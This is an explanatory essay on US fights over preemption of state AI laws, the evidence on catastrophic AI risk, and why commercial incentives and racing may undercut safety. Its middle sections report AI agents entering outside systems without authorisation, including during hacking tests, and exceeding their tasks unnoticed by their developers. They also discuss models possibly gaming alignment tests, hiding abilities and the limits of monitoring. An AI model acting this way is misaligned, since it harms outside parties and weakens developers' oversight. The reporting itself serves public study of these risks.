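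House Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump publicly supported the push the next day. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties opposed it in a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

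The White House then returned to an executive order it had floated in November, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed it on 11 December. In it, he ordered Attorney General Bondi to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, which she did on 9 January. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

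The order could not void state laws by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a rule from an agency authorized by Congress. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, raised this objection within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers each later step of his campaign.

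Early in 2026 the administration pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia then attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. His victory shows that a Republican could defy the White House on this issue and still win, though one election in Utah proves little about the country.

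On 20 March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that repeated the order's call for a "minimally burdensome" standard. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

The task force got its chance to go to court in Colorado, where xAI sued on 9 April to block the state's AI Act before it took effect. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case. Proskauer, a law firm, thought this was the first time since Trump's order that the federal government had tried to get a state AI law struck down. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, yet allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument has nothing to do with compliance costs or conflicts between states, so even a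 victory would have settled little about the differences between state laws.

No court ruled on xAI's challenge to the Colorado AI Act. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the judge decided whether to grant a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024.

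Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. It would have overridden some state laws for three years. The White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Democrats were divided between those who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

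Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating a different deal, in which Congress would override some state AI laws and the administration would support bills to protect children online and combat deepfakes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Blackburn, who had led the revolt against the 2025 ban, was leading the talks.

In July the administration turned to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement suggesting that a law like Colorado's is void wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Later that month Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposed narrower preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to two House committees and that no AI bill had reached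 the House floor by mid-September.

At the start of December 2026, still no federal statute overrode state AI laws, and neither the task force nor the trade commission had won a court ruling that did so. Democrats will control the House from January. Technology companies had also lost a fight in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over preemption that week.

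### The states' reply

State officials mainly object that Congress wants them to stop regulating AI without offering a replacement. Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, said during the defence-bill fight that "we have to allow states to take the lead" because Washington had failed to write suitable legislation. On 16 June 2026 more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption from the Obernolte-Trahan plan. They warned that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the threats from Washington, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

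The other part of their reply is that states can test rules before the whole country adopts them. In 1932 Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state may serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Colorado is a fair example, since its legislature passed a broad law and then narrowed it. Congress has also borrowed from the states. The FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and SB 53 already covered transparency and incident reporting.

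The comparison of states to laboratories works less well for frontier models than for most things states regulate. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about how it tests that model affects users in Texas, who had no vote on it. No one can compare a regulated state with an unregulated one to see which has fewer disasters, because both use the same model. States can still learn how much a report costs to write and whether officials find it useful, and the compliance-cost argument most needs evidence on those two questions.

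### Preemption with and without a federal standard

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that supporters of preemption pushed for it twice in 2025 without offering a meaningful federal standard, and that both attempts caused an uproar across the political spectrum. The 2026 bills do contain such a standard, but they differ over whether it should be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may build on.

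| Type of preemption | A stricter state law | A state with no law of its own | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal standard | Cannot be enforced | Developers have no AI safety duties | The ban that the Senate struck in 2025 |
| Federal ceiling | Gives way in the areas the federal law covers | Developers have the federal duties | The FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| Federal floor | Stands | Developers have the federal duties | Trahan's proposal of November 2026 |

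A federal ceiling lowers compliance costs by removing duplicate duties, however strict the federal duties are, while the ban proposed in 2025 would have removed duties altogether. The patchwork argument therefore supports a strict national law as much as a weak one. People who use it to defend a ban with no federal standard need another argument to show that the duties themselves are not worth having.

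As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would place fairly narrow limits on state regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in its three areas, but would not affect general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchasing. Most of the laws that burden a start-up selling hiring software would remain, so the bill would mainly simplify compliance for the largest developers, which can best afford the paperwork.

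On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. This would guarantee a minimum of protection in every state, but it would not end the patchwork, because states could still add different requirements. An agency or a court would also have to decide which laws count as "more protective". If a state demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits, for example, a developer would not know which rules applied until that decision was made.

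## The claim that the risks are speculative, and the evidence

How much companies should pay to comply with safety rules depends on whether the rules prevent harm. Sceptics say that catastrophe from AI is conjecture, that AI has so far caused only ordinary harms such as fraud and faulty software, and that law should follow evidence. Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting all of them. For example, they might think catastrophe is unproven and still want a law that makes companies collect evidence about it.

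### The sceptics and their critics

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most careful sceptical case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. Hospitals, banks and factories need years to reorganise around a new tool, and they move slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The paper presents this slow change as the median outcome, not a certainty. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and judges preparation for catastrophic risks to be "on track", with work still to do.

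Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They put the risk of an AI seizing power in this category. They still want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty, and for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. But they oppose drastic action based on the idea that superintelligent AI would be hard to control, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they think such restrictions would make things much worse by concentrating power and weakening everyone else's defences.

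A legal scholar's review in Jotwell points out that they object only to what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, and their example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, so people who cite them against all AI law go further than they do.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason not to legislate from forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted AI's technical progress with what they call eerie accuracy, but he was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. They conclude that institutions should get better at reacting quickly to surprises. The advice is sensible, but Kokotajlo's mistakes also count against confident predictions that change will be slow.

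Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S.", because current models understood the world less well than a cat does. Earlier that year he had compared demands for safe superintelligence to a demand for safe jet airliners in 1925. Engineers had to invent the jet engine first, and then spent decades making it reliable.

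The comparison with aircraft is his better argument, though it holds only if early failures are small enough to learn from. The comparison with cats has become a poor guide to danger, because a model may understand little about the physical world and still find weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues against putting speculative risks in a separate category and giving them low priority. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the danger is real, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, the figure used earlier in the delay calculation. Being unsure whether a risk exists therefore doesn't make it negligible. The sceptics' best answer is that both inputs are guesses, and someone who starts with one in a thousand instead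 of one in five gets a risk 200 times smaller.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already falsified some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. If so, AI's abilities are growing faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but that doesn't settle how quickly society will adopt it.

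### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence of harm that has already happened. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

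Much of this fits the sceptical view. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness, and the tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. It said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This suggests that organisations should fix their own security first, whatever the law requires of AI developers.

But attacks that are faster and cheaper can do more damage even if each one is familiar. The NCSC said that AI can find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. His forecast counts against Marc Andreessen's argument that AI will let defenders keep up.

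Defenders have benefited too. Richard Horne, the agency's head, said at the launch of its annual review on 3 November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The agency reported its marked rise in attacks only three weeks later, so evidence of this kind can go out of date quickly.

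The NCSC issued another warning on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, and the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The test demonstrated a capability without harming anyone, but criminals may soon have a similar one if open-weight models keep trailing the best public models by only a few months.

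### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. They come from the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

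Companies that sell AI have a reason to make their models sound powerful, so outside confirmation matters. Britain's cyber agency, which the American government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Neither company described any attack that used the weaknesses, so the harm is still inferred, though the inference is fairly short. Someone who found the same weaknesses and kept them secret could use them against anyone who had not yet switched, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The companies are withholding their methods because publishing them would help attackers. Legislators who insist on public proof in such a case would be waiting for the information that makes an attack possible.

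The discovery also supports the companies' case for writing their own safety standards. They tested the models' cryptographic abilities before releasing them and promptly told the government, which called for a faster switch.

### AI agents that entered outside systems

Cyberattacks and other misuse need a person with bad intentions, but in 2026 developers also disclosed cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) did things nobody had asked them to do. The best known was the July intrusion into Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents.

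On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth case, from January, that the original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models were switched off, as is standard for such tests. Anthropic notified everyone affected, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

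A sceptic can reasonably blame the configuration error, since a model told that everything is simulated has less reason to hold back. Anthropic itself once took this view, writing to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but then walked the letter back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled this better.

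The configuration error doesn't explain what happened at Britain's AI Security Institute, where testers had enabled internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That rate, about one run in five, comes from a hacking test with the model's cyber safeguards off, which is not how customers would normally use it. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard.

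On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and data from the Census Bureau, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to the commission's data. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal agencies and at government sites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

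The known harm to these websites was negligible. *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, reports that the incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge, which is more worrying. Sam Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents. A company that doesn't notice when its agents misbehave harmlessly can't be relied on to notice something worse in time.

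These cases show that agents sometimes cross boundaries when nobody is watching. They are weaker evidence for the greater fear, a system that its developers know about and cannot stop. To infer that danger from these cases, one has to assume that more capable agents will keep behaving this way and will become harder to correct. Some developers appear to take that possibility seriously. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the incidents to improve safety.

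Developers also test for alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what they intend. Good scores are only modest reassurance because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It also cited a study in which a model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and the report described how much these abilities raise the real danger as very uncertain.

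Anthropic has since reported more worrying evidence. In an October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei said that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. He added that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending Anthropic's safety record, and his reply doesn't show how close any of those attempts came to working. If the blocks worked as he described, they prevented harm but left little public evidence that it would have occurred.

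The LessWrong response to Narayanan and Kapoor calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. This risk is hard to dismiss as speculative in their sense, because states have built biological weapons and the probability of an attack is clearly not zero. How much AI adds to the risk is uncertain. Resilience would help regardless, because detecting outbreaks and producing vaccines faster would also limit a natural pandemic, but it would do less for people infected before a vaccine was ready.

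### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is harder to test for than skill at virology. One of the most detailed public assessments of it is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers models up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says that the 186-page report considers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

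Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment. Its argument has several parts:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- A severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- If a fault appears only in certain situations, Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe.

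Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. Models might hide more or recognise tests more often than the company thinks, or their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

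METR's review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic allowed some severe criticism through, though such a veto would normally make readers suspicious of a favourable review.

Sceptics can fairly cite METR's agreement that the risk was low. But if the models were safe mainly because they could not yet do much damage, the July estimate becomes less useful as they improve. METR's findings are therefore a poor reason to assume that the next generation will be safe.

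In a companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This suggests that the risk assessment might soon change, although crossing the threshold would not mean that any harm had happened.

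METR had far more access to Anthropic's data this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so publishing it would probably not have ended the disagreement.

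Cotra thinks the science is not yet developed enough to justify the current enthusiasm for outside audits. Auditors need a clear claim to check and an accepted way to check it, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She argues that companies need to publish their evidence about risk before anyone can develop good safety standards. The lack of settled methods supports the sceptics' complaint that the science is immature, but developers' assurances of safety depend on the same science.

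### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI's abilities improve quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes longer to gather, so early rules may not work and late ones may come after serious harm. David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980.

The four years since the release of ChatGPT have passed without an AI catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1% a year, the chance of four years without one would have been 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the annual risk had been 10%, the chance would still have been 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The record is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. The models of 2023 could also do far less than those of 2026, so their record is a poor guide to what more capable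 models will do.

This calculation shows that waiting for a catastrophe is a very slow way to find out how large the risk is. It doesn't show that the risk is 10%, and sceptics are right that nobody has measured it. Near misses are more useful evidence because they are more common, which is why airlines study them rather than wait for a crash. The cases of AI agents entering outside systems could provide this kind of evidence, but only if developers look for them and share what they find.

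Gathering evidence may itself require law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reducing uncertainty should be a major policy goal, and mandatory incident reporting would serve that goal without assuming that superintelligence is near. The demand that law follow evidence is a reasonable objection to licensing, but a weak objection to rules that require companies to disclose what they know.

The two sides could also agree in advance on what would change their minds.

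| Risk | Should make a sceptic more worried | Should make a worried person less so |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI-assisted attackers do lasting damage to well-defended organisations | Losses fall for several years while attackers use better models |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | An agent conceals its actions or resists correction in ordinary use, with its safeguards on | Each new generation misbehaves less, even when it cannot recognise a test |
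| Biological weapons | Novices with a model complete laboratory work that similar novices without one cannot | Repeated trials with the newest models find no such difference |

Researchers can run the biological trials safely with harmless organisms, and the losses from cyberattacks will become clearer as victims report them. The evidence about agents will be the hardest to obtain, because evaluators would need a reliable way to stop models from recognising tests and enough access to see how a company's agents behave in its everyday work.

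## Why safety researchers distrust commercial incentives

Companies hold most of the evidence about how their own models behave, so it matters whether they profit from looking for and fixing faults. Free-market writers expect that they do, because unsafe products drive customers away. Many safety researchers think this is true of everyday faults but not of rare, very large accidents. In 2026 the heads of some frontier developers said much the same about their own industry.

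The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former Treasury official, separates the question of whether the leading companies should slow down to work on safety from whether they will. A chief executive may sincerely believe that the companies should slow down and still not do it. Moving staff and computing power from capability to safety pays only if an extra dollar spent on safety earns at least as much as an extra dollar spent on capability. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and a company in that position needs investors who expect it to keep growing fast.

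### Three market failures

The most basic problem is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide to risk it. When criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer, but the developer and its customers don't have to count that harm when they agree on a price. A developer that skips a precaution saves its full cost but bears only part of the added risk. More careful rivals then have higher costs and may feel they have to skip it too. In principle, courts could correct this by making developers pay for all the harm they cause.

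Customers could also reward careful developers, but only if they can recognise them. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the developers sell a carefully built model worth $110 a month to a customer, and half sell a carelessly built one worth $90. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay about $100. If the carefully built model costs $105 a month to supply, its developer loses money and either drops the precautions or leaves the market. Customers end up with the carelessly built model, although they would have paid $107 for one they knew was carefully built.

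Frontier models are much harder to inspect than cars. METR's reviewers saw more of Anthropic's evidence than any customer does, and they still weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A trusted audit would help customers choose, but it would do less for people who never buy AI and could still be hurt by it.

Bankruptcy limits what even a perfect court could do. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a $2 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%. Its expected value to society is

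0.005 × $2 trillion = $10 billion a year.

The developer is worth $200 billion. If the accident happens and a court orders it to pay for everything, it can lose only the $200 billion it has. The measure is therefore worth

0.005 × $200 billion = $1 billion a year

to the firm. If the measure costs $3 billion a year, society would come out $7 billion ahead, but the firm would lose $2 billion, so a firm that cares only about money won't take it. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

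This measure would pay for itself only if the firm were worth more than $600 billion, so a large, diversified company such as Google has better incentives here than a start-up with the same model. Some measures would be worth nothing to the smaller firm. If a precaution left the chance of the accident at 1% but reduced the damage from $2 trillion to $300 billion, society would gain $17 billion a year, but the firm would gain nothing because either accident would bankrupt it.

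The accident's size and probability are invented, and someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller will conclude that the measure isn't worth taking for either the firm or society. But whatever the probability, if the damage is ten times what the firm can lose, the firm will value any reduction in the risk at a tenth of what that reduction is worth to society.

### What customers and reputations can do

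The market is good at correcting many kinds of faults. A business that lets an AI agent handle its invoices will pay more for one that doesn't invent figures or delete files. Much of the research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, so developers have reason to fund it even when no law requires it.

Reputation matters for larger failures too. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and the grounding that followed cost the company more than $20 billion. A frontier developer whose model caused a comparable disaster could expect to lose customers, staff and political support. But Boeing had good reason to fear such a loss and still sold the aircraft. A company's reputation is also part of its value, so the $200 billion in the example already includes it, and fear of losing it can't raise the firm's stake above that amount.

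Executives and engineers don't care only about money. They would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, and some choose employers on safety grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

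This is a real market force, and it costs little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei concedes that the approach works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that if the industry's best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes, a company that races to lead in order to spread them may do more harm than good.

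### Racing to the Precipice

None of this yet includes the pressure that rivals put on each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
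2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The number *e* stands for enmity. A team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

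Teams in this model can't pass the harm on to others, since a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. They take risks anyway, because a team that gives up a little safety gets a better chance of winning. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on

*s* = μ / (*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller.

Having more teams reduces safety because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless, but cutting corners improves its chances by just as much as before.

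If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake.

Solving the model for μ = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

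| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the risk in the model is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose by being careful. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the model's parameters, and which is worse can switch when skill matters little and enmity is only partial. An extra team can also reduce the risk slightly if enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, since the winner is then likely to be more skilled.

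These percentages depend on a few assumptions and are not forecasts. The main assumption is that there is one prize and the first team takes it. In the actual market, several companies sell frontier models at once, and a developer that finishes three months behind the leader still has customers. The race model fits better if AI is about to speed up AI research so much that a short lead becomes permanent. It also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, which is false for work that makes an AI system more reliable. In the model, the teams choose once, can't make agreements and face no laws. The results also depend heavily on μ. For two teams with full enmity and no information, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 50%.

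The model shows that a race can be dangerous even if every team fully understands the risk and would suffer from it. Better-informed or better-intentioned executives would not be enough to prevent that unless they did not mind which team won.

### What developers asked for in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the companies' own statements began to sound much like the model. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, a weaker request than asking it to slow development now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)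 quoted one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who went further and said that survival required coordination to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was among those who resigned in September. He warned that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Siddiqui (2026) recounts in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. These estimates of the risk are personal judgements,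 but they are still evidence about incentives because people who hold them kept building the systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published days after Coxon left, Amodei (2026) argued that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. He had changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was his fear that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

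Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. But Anthropic had also said that one laboratory pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else (quoted in Downes's 2026 commentary on the essay). The Trump administration made the same argument about countries, saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*,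 2026).

OpenAI's proposal came in two parts. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity could serve as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. A model that is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words has a perplexity of 8. Developers could adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

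Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories are not left behind, but they also credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

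Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. A cap on perplexity would be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

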